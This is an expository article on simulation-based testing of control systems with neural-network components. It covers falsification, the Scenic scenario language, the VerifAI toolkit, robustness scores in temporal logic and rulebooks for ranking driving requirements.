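# Model-based fuzz testing and counterexample analysis for control systems with machine-learning components

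## Control systems with learned components and how they are tested

Model-based fuzz testing tests control systems that include a neural network. Engineers describe the system's surroundings in a formal language and draw many varied test conditions from that description. They then run the whole system in a simulator under each condition and check every run against a written requirement. Counterexample analysis means finding out why runs failed, sorting the failed runs into groups and using them to repair the system. Most of the worked examples involve cars, and a few involve aircraft.

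A neural network of this kind is a learned component, meaning a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training data. An engineer can read a hand-written braking rule line by line and work out where it will fail, but a trained network's behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights that cannot be read this way. Engineers usually find a mistake only by running the network on an input that triggers it, so testing such a system is largely a search for those inputs.

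### From a wrong label to a crash

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a small example of a control system with a learned component, a simulated automatic emergency brake. A radar measures the distance to anything within 30 metres. Beyond that range, the system depends on a camera and a neural network that labels each image as containing a car or not. The controller uses the label, distance and speed to decide whether to do nothing, warn the driver, brake, or brake fully because a crash is unavoidable. Braking changes the car's speed, which changes the distance to the obstacle and therefore what the camera records next. This cycle, in which sensing, control, physical motion and surroundings affect one another, is called the closed loop.

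In one test the car approached a stationary vehicle from 45 metres away at 27 miles per hour (about 43 km/h). The image was dim and the stationary vehicle stood in the middle of the road, where AlexNet, an image classifier, failed to recognise it. The warning did not come in time and the cars collided. The run's robustness value, which is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when the run violates it, was −23.86. The researchers then moved the stationary vehicle sideways to where the network recognised it, and kept the speed and distance the same. The value rose to 9.09 and the cars did not collide.

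Many of the network's errors were harmless. At 25 miles per hour and the same 45 metres, the system stopped safely even though the network had missed the obstacle. A second network, Inception-v3, made an isolated mistake on a picture of a car less than five metres away, but this had no effect because the brake relies on radar at that distance. An accuracy figure for the network alone would count these errors the same as harmful ones.

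### Why the requirement covers the whole system

Formal verification requires a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a module that distinguishes humans from other objects on the road, for which it is unclear what the specification would be.

It is hard to specify formally what a perception network must do because its input is raw pixels. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, each between 0 and 255, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible images, and hardly any of them look like a road. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception systems with the help of simulators, describes two obstacles. First, nobody can describe which of these arrays are meaningful pictures, so nobody can state the inputs for which the network has to be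 right. Second, the requirement that the network detect every pedestrian refers to pedestrians, which the pixels do not identify. Stating that requirement formally would take a flawless procedure for identifying pedestrians from pixels, and such a procedure could be used in the car instead of the network. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the same difficulty in terms of logic, because a specification language needs a vocabulary of objects and relations, and a pixel array does not supply one.

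The usual workaround is to specify requirements for the closed loop and give the network no specification of its own. For example, "The car always stays more than five metres from the obstacle" refers only to physical quantities, which a simulator can supply exactly because it placed the obstacle. VerifAI, a testing toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, takes this approach (Dreossi, Fremont et al., *VERIFAI*, 2019).

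A failing run does not by itself show whether the network or the controller caused the failure. To separate the two, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia ran their brake twice over the same range of speeds and distances, once with a hypothetical network that was always right and once with one that was always wrong. If the car crashed even with perfect perception, the network could not be the cause of the crash. The conditions worth examining further were those in which the car was safe with the first network but crashed with the second.

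### Proof, falsification and fuzzing

Several methods go by similar names, and they differ a good deal in what a result entitles anyone to believe.

| Method | What it takes in | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A mathematical model of the system and its surroundings; a requirement | No behaviour of the model breaks the requirement |
| Falsification | A simulator; a range of test conditions; a requirement | The simulated system can fail, with an example. An unsuccessful search settles nothing |
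| Model-based fuzz testing | A simulator; a probability distribution over test conditions; usually a requirement | How the simulated system behaves across the variety described, including how often it fails there |
| Ordinary software fuzzing | A program; a generator of unusual inputs | The program crashes or misbehaves on a particular input. A clean run settles nothing |

Proof would be the best of these if it were available. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia say that one cannot expect it for models with strongly non-linear physics and components that nobody can inspect. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) likewise warn in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* that the complexity of autonomous systems may rule out formal verification. Mathematicians can prove some properties of a neural network on its own, which is useful, but these proofs do not cover what the car does with the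 network's output.

Falsification searches directly for failures. In the 2017 formulation, a model is a triple M = (S, U, sim), where S is the set of system states, U is the set of inputs, and sim is a simulator that computes the next state from the current state, the input and the time. Given a requirement φ, falsification looks for a starting state and a sequence of inputs for which the simulated run violates φ. Such a test condition, together with its run, is a counterexample. The search stops when it finds a counterexample or uses up its computing budget, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the system satisfies φ.

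Model-based fuzz testing runs many random variations of a scenario and does not have to search for failures. Because the tests are drawn at random, the share that fail gives some indication of how often failures occur, but only under the distribution the engineers specified, which may differ from the one on real roads.

The term "fuzz testing" comes from software engineering, where it means running a program on many generated files or messages to see whether it crashes. Some software fuzzers also work from a formal model, such as a grammar of valid inputs. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge this and claim novelty only for applying the idea to physical systems. In a physical system, each test is a simulation that unfolds over time, and the result must be judged against an explicit requirement about distances, speeds or positions rather than by whether a program crashes.

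### Semantic features

Much of the research on neural network errors concerns pixel-level adversarial examples. An attacker changes many pixels very slightly, within a mathematical bound on the total change, until the network gives a wrong answer about an image that looks unaltered to a person. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) contrasts these with changes that a person can see and that could occur naturally, such as different weather in front of an autonomous vehicle. These visible changes are more useful for testing cars because conditions such as fog occur without an attacker.

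Semantic features are quantities that describe a scene, such as the time of day, a car's position or the colour of an obstacle. The braking study used only three, each scaled from 0 to 1: the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the image. A program turned each set of three values into a picture, so the search covered a three-dimensional cube instead of a space with 1.8 million dimensions.

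The results are also easier to interpret. After testing 1,000 points in the cube, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia saw that AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss cars in the middle of the road, and they suspected that it had been trained on too few images of the latter. This finding is much more useful to a developer than a list of altered pixel values would be.

Someone has to choose the features, which limits what the search can find. A search over position, distance and brightness cannot find failures caused by rain or weaknesses that exist only at the level of pixels.

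### One pass through the toolkit

VerifAI connects these pieces in a loop, and one of its test cases covers most of the steps. In this test, a broken-down car blocks the road behind some traffic cones, and the car under test has to change lanes to get past. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the lane change begins when the estimate drops below 15 metres.

The loop begins with a scenario program, a short program that defines a probability distribution over test conditions. VerifAI's users write it in the Scenic language or list the features and their ranges directly. The cone scenario included small changes in the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the car under test.

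A sampler then picks a value for each feature. A passive sampler ignores earlier results, while an active one uses them to choose the next test. VerifAI sends the chosen values to the simulator, here the commercial robotics simulator Webots, which runs the scene and returns a record of everything that moved. The toolkit does not depend on how the simulator works internally, so users can connect one they already have.

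Next, a monitor checks the record against the requirement, which here was that the car keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot while changing lanes. The monitor's score goes back to the sampler if the sampler is active. Failing runs go into an error table with a row for each counterexample and a column for each semantic feature. Analyzing the table can show which features are associated with failure. To repair the network, developers can retrain it on new images generated from the table. Dreossi and colleagues report that this improved accuracy, though in a separate experiment on pictures of cars rather than cones.

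The search found a crash that occurred when the broken-down car was orange. According to the published paper, the network detected that car instead of the cones, so the approaching car began its lane change too early, did not complete it, and crashed. In the preprint by Dreossi and colleagues, the network failed to detect the cones and the lane change began too late. Both versions include the orange car and the crash, but they differ on how one led to the other. The disagreement is a warning that a counterexample does not by itself show why a system failed.

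The toolkit's example of fuzz testing is based on a real accident. In March 2017, in Tempe, Arizona, a driver turning left hit a self-driving Uber that was going straight through an intersection. Two lanes of stopped traffic blocked their view of each other. The researchers wrote a scenario program for the scene and varied the starting positions at random. They also gave the self-driving car a warning from an imagined "smart intersection", to find out how early the warning had to come for the car to avoid the crash reliably.

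### Where the tools came from

The search methods are older than the interest in neural networks. Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011) already used numerical optimisation and random search to look for simulated runs of control systems that violated requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. The 2017 braking study, co-written by Breach's creator, Alexandre Donzé, used Breach and added a separate analysis of the neural network. Donzé and his co-authors believed it was the first work to falsify such requirements for closed-loop systems with learned components. A year later Georgios Fainekos, who co-wrote S-TaLiRo, and his colleagues published their own method for autonomous vehicles with learned components. In 2019, VerifAI combined falsification, fuzz testing, error tables and retraining, all based on one description of the semantic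 features.

The first version of VerifAI worked with an earlier Scenic that could not describe how other road users behave and react during a run. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with SCENIC and VERIFAI* (2021) added that ability. The toolkit can now run simulations in parallel, using five worker processes by default, according to VerifAI's *Running Falsification in Parallel*. VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* explains how to test against several requirements at once and rank them by importance.

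VerifAI's documentation still describes a tool for guided simulation, used for falsification, fuzz testing, counterexample analysis, data augmentation and parameter tuning. The 2019 paper announced plans to add symbolic methods, which reason about whole sets of conditions at once, but the documentation's summary of the current version does not include them. According to VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies*, two of the original examples depend on an outdated software package and cannot easily be run at the moment, and the cones and intersection examples still require the 2018 edition of Webots. VerifAI's publication list includes two studies of industrial use from 2020: one of a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi, and one that took tests of an autonomous car from simulation into the real world.

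## Describing the environment as a probabilistic program

Engineers usually write scenario programs in Scenic, a language developed at the University of California. The code looks much like Python, but each run of a program gives a different scene.

Testers need a special language because purely random scenes are mostly useless. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of placing twelve cars uniformly at random. Many would face sideways or backwards, and some would overlap. Testers want scenes that obey a few rules and otherwise vary freely. A Scenic program of about 20 lines can generate any number of different traffic jams.

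### Objects, regions and distributions

A program begins by importing a world model, a library that defines the kinds of object a simulator supports and the map they occupy. The map consists of regions such as `road` and `curb`. A region can have a preferred direction at every point, which for a road is the direction of traffic.

The word `Car` alone creates a car, because the library supplies default values. The car appears at a uniformly random point on the road and faces the direction of traffic there. One object must be named `ego`. It is the reference point for the scene, and in driving tests it is normally the car under test.

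Users override the defaults only for the properties they care about. `Range(20, 40)` stands for a number drawn uniformly between 20 and 40, and `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the ego car and up to 10 metres to either side. Its heading still follows the road. For a badly parked car, the program picks a random visible point on the kerb, places a car half a metre to the left of it and turns the car 10 to 20 degrees away from the road's direction. The car's position depends on its width, which depends on its model, and Scenic works out the order of these calculations.

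The command `mutate` adds random noise to an object's position and heading, which turns one known failure into many near copies. A program can also specify ranges for the car under test. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, includes an example program with ranges for the ego car's target speed and braking force. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) added three-dimensional geometry, which lets objects have exact shapes.

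### Constraints and rejection sampling

By default, Scenic requires every object to lie inside the workspace, not overlap another object and be visible from the ego object. Users can turn off the visibility rule for a single object, such as a car that starts out of sight and appears later. They can add further conditions with `require`. For example, the hard constraint `require carB can see ego` removes every scene in which `carB` faces away from the ego car.

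A soft constraint includes a probability p, as in `require[0.5] carB can see ego`. The first version of the paper, *Scenic* (2018), defines this to mean that Scenic enforces the condition with probability p and otherwise ignores it. Some scenes will satisfy the condition by chance even when Scenic ignores it. If the condition would hold with probability q without the constraint, adding the constraint raises that probability to p + (1 − p)q, which is always at least p. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the result is 0.6.

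According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, a page of the language's documentation, the software produces a scene in four steps:

1. It decides at random which soft constraints apply to this scene.
2. It asks an external sampler, if there is one, for the values of any external parameters.
3. It draws a value for every distribution in the program.
4. It checks the result against all the requirements in force. If any of them fails, it discards the values and goes back to step 2.

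After a rejection, the loop returns to step 2 and keeps the choice made in step 1. If Scenic repeated that choice after every rejection, scenes with the soft constraint switched on would be underrepresented, because they are rejected more often than the others. In the example above, the condition would then hold in only a third of the finished scenes.

This method, rejection sampling, keeps the relative probabilities of acceptable scenes unchanged. If a fraction r of the candidates is acceptable, finding a scene takes 1/r attempts on average, or a thousand if one candidate in a thousand is acceptable. Scenic limits the number of attempts by default, because an impossible requirement would otherwise keep the loop running forever. Before sampling, it also analyses the program and excludes some parts of the map where no acceptable scene can exist.

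Requirements can also shift distributions that the programmer did not mean to change. Long lorries overlap their neighbours more often than small cars do, so Scenic rejects more of the scenes that contain them. The generated scenes therefore have fewer lorries than the program's distribution over vehicle types specifies.

### Behaviours that react during a run

Describing a driver who pulls out as another car approaches takes more than a starting position, so Scenic provides behaviours, which are functions that run alongside the simulation. At every time step, Scenic collects an action from each moving object, sends the actions to the simulator, advances the simulation by one step and reads back the new positions and speeds. Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* includes a behaviour that makes a car wait until the ego car is within 15 metres and then drive off along its lane. Users can also interrupt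 one behaviour with another, so that a car follows its lane, brakes fully whenever an object comes within five metres, and then resumes following the lane.

Behaviours can also contain randomness. In one of the documentation's examples, a car's reaction distance to pedestrians is sampled once, at the start of the run, but its braking strength is sampled again at every step in which it brakes. Two runs from the same starting scene can therefore end differently, and replaying a failure exactly requires the values sampled during the run as well as the scene.

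Constraints can also apply over time. `require always` specifies that a condition must hold at every step, and `require eventually` specifies that it must hold at least once. When a run violates such a constraint, Scenic discards the run and samples a new one, which takes much more computation than discarding a scene before the simulation starts.

These `require` statements determine which tests count, so the car's safety requirement belongs in the monitor. If an author wrote "the car always stays five metres from the obstacle" as a `require always` statement, Scenic would discard every run in which the car came too close, and the system would seem to pass every test.

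### The left-turn crash, line by line

Dreossi and colleagues published a simplified version of their program for the Tempe accident, in which stopped traffic hid a self-driving car and a left-turning car from each other. It uses Scenic's 2019 notation. In current Scenic, `Car` becomes `new Car` and the interval `(-0.5, 0.5)` becomes `Range(-0.5, 0.5)`.

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `ego = Car on egoLane.median` | Places the car going straight at a random point on the midline of its lane |
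| `Car on leftTurnLane.median` | Places the turning car at a random point on the midline of the left-turn lane |
| `spot = OrientedPoint on blockLane.median` | Picks a random point, with a direction, in the lane of stopped traffic |
| `laneNoise = (-0.5, 0.5)` | Draws a sideways shift of up to half a metre |
| `Car at spot offset by laneNoise @ 0` | Places a stopped car at that point, moved sideways by the shift |
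| `Car at spot2 offset by laneNoise @ (-5, -8)` | Places another stopped car 5 to 8 metres further back |

No line defines `spot2`. Dreossi and colleagues describe the listing as partial, so the definition was presumably in a line they cut.

Each sample from this program is a complete starting arrangement of four cars, with an exact position and heading for each car and a value for every other property the library defines. The gap behind the first stopped car might be 6.2 metres in one sample and 7.5 metres in the next. Leaving `spot2` aside, five random numbers determine the layout: the positions of the two moving cars along their lanes, the position of the first stopped car, the sideways shift and the gap. Scenic draws the shift only once, on the fourth line, so both stopped cars get the same value.

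Whether the cars in the sample collide depends on how they drive, which Dreossi and colleagues left to controllers outside the listing. The turning car tried to follow an ideal path computed from OpenStreetMap data. The other car either held its speed or braked hard when it received the warning. In later versions of Scenic, an author could write the turning driver as a behaviour in the same program.

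### Letting a search algorithm choose the values

Originally, every distribution in a Scenic program was fixed, so earlier test results could not affect how later samples were drawn. This is fine for fuzz testing but leaves an active sampler nothing to adjust.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, added external parameters to Scenic to solve this. An external parameter can appear anywhere a distribution can, and a separate algorithm supplies its value. For example, a program might draw the colours of two cars from a realistic distribution while a method such as Bayesian optimisation chooses the distance between them. Scenic obtains the external values first, then treats the program like any other.

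When Scenic rejects a scene, no simulation runs, so the search algorithm gets no robustness value. For example, the algorithm might propose a distance of five metres, and Scenic might then draw other values that make two cars overlap. Treating the proposal as a bad one could be a mistake, because the overlap may come from a value the algorithm did not choose, and the car might fail at exactly five metres. By default, the algorithm receives a special value that marks the rejection, which avoids an invented score but gives no information about how dangerous that distance is.

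In the taxiing study, Fremont and colleagues wrote a program for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway using a neural network that processes camera images. The program draws a time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. In two thirds of the samples there is no rain and all six cloud types are equally likely. In the rest, the amount of rain lies between 25% and 100%, and only cloud types that go with rain can occur. The aircraft starts up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and at an angle of up to 30 degrees.

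The team chose starting positions from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline within the ten seconds allowed, so a failure is never due to an impossible start. They set a lower limit on rain because the X-Plane flight simulator seemed to draw none below about 25%. Without that limit, some samples labelled as rainy would have shown the network a dry runway.

### OpenSCENARIO and RoadLogic

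The car industry has its own standard, OpenSCENARIO, published by the standards body ASAM. Its two versions have little in common apart from the name, according to *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026). The concrete version, OpenSCENARIO XML, sets out step by step what each vehicle does and what triggers each manoeuvre, and a simulator can execute it directly.

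OpenSCENARIO DSL, the constraint-based version, describes what has to happen but not how. In an example from Bartocci and colleagues, an overtaking car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another car in the same lane, moves to a lane on its left, passes the other car, and returns to the other car's lane 5 to 10 metres in front. The description contains no steering commands or speeds, so another program has to find a motion that meets these constraints.

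RoadLogic is an open-source program that generates simulated driving runs from such a description. It first converts the description into a state machine whose transitions carry the conditions. It then makes a plan using answer set programming, in which a solver finds combinations that satisfy all the facts and rules the programmer has stated. The solver works on a coarse grid with cells one metre long and one lane wide, and its rules forbid collisions and lane changes in immediate succession. A motion planner turns the plan into realistic driving, and a monitor checks the simulated run against the original description. If the run does not match, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

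Bartocci and colleagues tried this on seven descriptions, including following, overtaking and avoiding a parked car. They generated ten simulations for each, and all 70 matched their descriptions. Most took minutes to generate. However, the ten simulations for each description were very similar, because the solver tends to produce a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. When the team drew starting distances and other values at random before calling the solver, the simulations varied much more, but some no longer matched the description and others timed out. The scenarios also involved only a few vehicles.

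One scenario generated as an overtake met every condition in the description but was not an overtake. The first car moved into the left lane and got ahead, and then the second car changed lanes and ended up behind it. The description did not require the second car to stay in its lane. Such a test is useful for finding gaps in a description, but it provides little information about overtaking.

Bartocci and colleagues group Scenic with OpenSCENARIO XML as languages in which the user must specify how a scenario unfolds. This is fair for behaviours, which are written as step-by-step code, but less so for starting scenes, which can be described mostly through constraints. Scenic's advantage for fuzz testing is that it assigns probabilities to scenarios. A solver's plans all fit the description, but the order in which it finds them has no statistical meaning, so the share of failures among them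 does not estimate how often the system fails.

### Connecting Scenic to the Autoware driving stack

*VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) connects Scenic to Autoware, an open-source driving system that covers perception, planning and control and has run on real vehicles. Scenic reads maps in the OpenDRIVE format, while Autoware and its simulator, AWSIM, use Lanelet2, so VAST builds lane shapes from the Lanelet2 boundary points and passes them to Scenic as ordinary regions. The programs also keep time differently, so VAST advances the simulator by one step only when Scenic requests it, which keeps the other vehicles' behaviours synchronized with the physics. Scenic sets the test car's start and destination, and Autoware makes all the driving decisions in between.

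Ito and Azumi then measured how much a more specific description helps, using an intersection where buildings hide crossing traffic. In the first version, the other vehicle started anywhere on its approach lane and set off after a random delay. In the second, it started near the intersection and set off when the test car came close. They ran each version 25 times and counted the runs with a dangerous encounter, in which the two vehicles passed through the same point less than two seconds apart or came within three seconds of a predicted collision. The count rose from 10 in the first version to 20 in the second, and the average time needed to find a dangerous encounter fell from 259.7 to 110.4 seconds.

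The second version improved on the first, but its encounters were less varied. All 20 were crossings with too short a gap, while the 10 in the first version were of mixed types. The other vehicle also drove faster on average in the second version, at 11.5 metres per second compared with 7.5, so its starting place was not the only difference between the versions.

Scenic took less than a tenth of a second to generate a scene, even with 16 other vehicles, while the simulation took between 100 and 160 seconds. For a system of this size, a more efficient scene generator would make little difference to the total running time.

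### Scenario programs written by language models

Writing these programs takes some skill, and several groups have tried to have language models write them from plain-English descriptions. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models and 14 ways of prompting them. They collected 146 Scenic programs with matching descriptions and set aside 30 as test cases, ten easy, ten medium and ten hard. Eleven researchers with automotive backgrounds then rated the results of five models, although only five of the researchers had used Scenic before.

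GPT-4o scored highest among the models, with 52.8 out of 100, while the human-checked reference programs scored 93.8. Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters, which runs on a local computer, reached about 88% of GPT-4o's score. The five models together earned 337 of 500 possible points on the easy cases but only 120 on the hard ones.

The automatic measurements cover more models. The table lists some of them, each with the prompting method that worked best for it. Similarity measures how closely the program's text matches the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

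| Model | Programs that compile | Programs that start a simulation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 70% | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% | 53% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 67% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 73% | 63% | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 83% | 77% | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 90% | 83% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 17% | 17% | 0.08 |

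Above a fairly small size, using a larger model helped little, and including examples in the prompt helped more. None of GPT-4o's programs compiled when the prompt had no examples. With three programs for similar scenes in the prompt, 67% compiled, and adding documentation and instructions to reason step by step raised the rate to 87%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

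Compiling is a weak test because, as Bauerfeind and colleagues point out, a file containing only comments would compile. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has the highest compilation rate in the table, but its simulations often left out important elements or added unrequested ones. The text-based scores were also poor measures of an individual program's quality. A program can run without errors and test the wrong situation, so somebody still has to compare the scenes with the description.

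### What the program leaves out

Like the choice of semantic features, the program limits what the tests can find. If it doesn't allow for water on the road, it will never generate a flooded road. An overly strict `require` statement can also exclude a dangerous arrangement along with the implausible ones. Neither problem shows up in the results, because the missing cases were never tested.

Creating scenarios can be partly automated. *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and colleagues, 2023) starts from a simplified logical model of highway traffic. For each combination of events of interest, the software generates an assertion that the combination can never happen, then runs a model checker, a program that systematically searches a formal model, to find a counterexample. Each counterexample is a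 new scenario. This finds combinations that an engineer might overlook, but someone still has to write the model, and the scenarios can't include events that the model omits.

The opposite mistake is to include unrealistic conditions or make rare ones far too common. In a second experiment with VAST, Ito and Azumi used roadside sensors to tell Autoware about hidden vehicles, and collisions fell from 39 to 20 in 50 runs. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to the simulated traffic, which never gave way to a vehicle in its path. Real drivers sometimes fail to give way, so these crashes are possible, but most drivers would brake if they could. A developer who redesigned the car around such crashes might make it too cautious in ordinary traffic.

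The distribution affects the failure rate as well as the kind of failure. In VAST's first experiment, the same driving software had dangerous encounters in 40% of runs under one description and 80% under the other. Estimating the failure rate on real roads requires a distribution based on evidence. Scenic programs can use distributions learned from data, for instance for the distance between cars, and *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses scenario programs to search recorded data for matching scenes.

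## Turning a safety requirement into a score

The monitor that checks each run needs a precise requirement, such as "the distance to the obstacle always stays above five metres" rather than the vague "brake in good time". With the distance requirement, the monitor can also calculate how close a run came to breaking it.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Engineers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic. Its simplest statements are inequalities about quantities in the run, such as speed ≤ 120, which are true or false at each moment. The operator "always", written G, means that a statement holds throughout an interval, and "eventually", written F, means that it holds at least once in the interval. For example, F[0,10](speed > 50) means that the car's speed exceeds 50 at some point in the first ten seconds. Metric temporal logic, an older and closely related language, has the same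 timed operators but applies them to plain true-or-false statements such as "the car is in third gear".

Engineers can also nest the operators. Suppose "offset" is an aircraft's distance in metres from the centreline of a runway. Then G[0,60] F[0,10](offset < 1) means that, from any moment in the first minute, the aircraft gets to within a metre of the centreline in the next ten seconds. It may drift further away, as long as it returns within those ten seconds.

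A few rules turn any of these formulas into a robustness value:

| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| Basic inequality, such as speed ≤ 120 | The margin at that moment, here 120 − speed |
| not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| always A, over an interval | The smallest value of A in the interval |
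| eventually A, over an interval | The largest value of A in the interval |

A requirement that joins two parts with "and" takes the smaller of their scores, because it fails if either part fails. Similarly, "always" takes the lowest score over time. A positive score means the requirement is met and a negative score means it is violated, but a score of zero can mean either. For example, a car whose speed peaks at exactly 120 scores zero on both "always at most 120", which it meets, and "always below 120", which it violates.

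### A worked example

In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) use a language model to choose test inputs. They explain the calculation with a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest and the simulation lasts 50 seconds. A test consists of ten numbers: seven throttle settings between 0 and 100 and three brake settings between 0 and 325. Each set is evenly spaced in time, and the program interpolates between the settings.

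The requirement is G[0,20](speed ≤ 120). The rule for inequalities gives a margin of 120 − speed(t) at each time t. The rule for "always" takes the smallest margin in the first 20 seconds, so the robustness value is 120 minus the peak speed in that period.

In one run, the throttle is fully open for the first three settings and closed for the other four, with no braking. The speed peaks at about 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the value is +0.42. The car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. In another run, the throttle stays fully open. The speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the value is −0.21 and the run is a counterexample.

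A pass-or-fail verdict would be the same for the run that peaked at 119.6 and the one that never exceeded 60. Their margins are 0.4 and 60, so a search program can use them to detect that more throttle brings the car closer to failure. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes this as the key to the whole approach, because it turns the search for a counterexample into the task of minimising a number. The program changes the inputs in whatever direction lowers the value, trying to get it below zero.

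*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) points out that no algorithm can prove, in general, that the value stays above zero in every possible run.

### Where the margin misleads a search

The margin helps only if it changes when the inputs change. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) gives a requirement for the same car for which the margin mostly stays the same. The car must never do all of the following in one run: exceed a speed of 50 in the first ten seconds, be in first gear at some point in the next ten, and be in fourth gear at some point in the ten after that.

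Suppose a run reaches 70 early, stays in third gear or above between 10 and 20 seconds, and later reaches fourth. Under the rules, its score is exactly 1. Braking harder leaves the score at 1 until the gearbox changes down to second, and then the score drops to 0. Ernst and Fejlek tried CMA-ES, a common search method that samples a cluster of inputs and moves it towards the better ones. The search almost always stopped immediately because neighbouring inputs all had the same score.

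Requirements that mention only gears have the same problem. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) reports that they can only receive a value of 0 or 1, and adds operators that average over time, so that a run gets partial credit for how long a condition lasts. On one problem, this raised the number of successful searches from 0 to 17 out of 20.

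The choice of units can also distort the score. Zhang and colleagues discuss the requirement that whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the car's speed must be above 20. "If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B", so the value at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 15, that is the larger of 1,000 and −5, and the value would still be 1,000 at any speed from 0 to 100. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the imbalance between the two terms 60 times worse without changing anything about the car.

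The factor used to rescale a score has to suit the requirement. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) considers a run with a value of 45 that comes entirely from a speed condition whose margin cannot exceed 50. Dividing by 50 gives 0.9, but dividing by 2,100, the largest possible margin for engine speed, gives 0.02 and makes a very safe run look like a near miss.

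Scaling two quantities to a similar size can make a search for violations less successful. Zhang and colleagues tested the requirement that speed stay below a limit and engine speed below 4,780 rpm, using five speed limits and 30 attempts for each. The existing tool Breach found a violation in an average of 11.2 attempts out of 30. When they multiplied the speed by ten, which brought the two quantities to a similar size, the average fell to 0.4 because Breach was now searching for a way to push the engine past 4,780 rpm, which no input could do. When they divided the speed by 100, its margin was nearly always the smaller one, and the average rose to 29.6. Their own method chooses one condition at a time to target, and it averaged between 27.6 and 29.4 at every scale they tried.

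A seemingly harmless addition to a requirement can also make counterexamples harder to find. Ernst and Fejlek ran CMA-ES from 50 random starting points on a requirement about engine speed, and 12 of the searches found a counterexample within 2,500 simulations. They then used "and" to add a condition about the car's speed. Any run that broke the original requirement also broke the longer one, but none of the searches found a counterexample to the longer one.

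The score also has kinks, because the moment or condition that determines the minimum can change abruptly. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say that minimums and maximums, together with the complexity of the simulated system, generally make the score non-smooth and non-convex. A search can therefore get stuck at an input where every small change raises the score, even though a very different input would cause a failure.

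### Ranking requirements with a rulebook

A car has to meet many requirements at once, and some matter more than others. Adding their scores into one weighted total can cause the same scaling problems, and enough minor faults can outweigh a crash. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed ranking the requirements instead.

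Each rule in a rulebook gives a run a violation score, which is zero if the run complies. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, a score of 0 or 1 would be a poor choice, because once a car had to break the limit, speeding for longer would not raise its score. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the run by the time spent above the limit, or by that time multiplied by the largest excess speed.

The rules form a graph in which arrows show which rules take priority. Avoiding a collision ranks above staying on the correct side of a double line, so a car may cross the line to avoid an obstacle. If crossing would mean hitting an oncoming car, one of the example rulebooks from Censi and colleagues ranks hitting the obstacle as the better outcome, because the car that crossed would be at fault for hitting the oncoming one. People could reasonably disagree with that ranking, and Censi and colleagues think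 national regulations based on public debate should ideally set the priorities.

A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with SCENIC and VERIFAI* (2021) added rulebooks to VerifAI, using robustness values, where lower is worse. Run X ranks ahead of run Y as a counterexample if, for every metric on which Y has the lower value, X has the lower value on a more important metric.

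*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with SCENIC and VERIFAI* illustrates the rule with six metrics, of which the fifth is more important than the third. Run A scores 1 on all six. Run B scores 2 on the third, 0 on the fifth and 1 on the rest. B does better than A on the third metric but worse on the fifth, which takes priority, so B is the more serious run. A third run, C, scores 0 on the first metric and 1 on the others. The rulebook does not rank the first metric against the fifth, so neither B nor C counts as more serious, and the search keeps both.

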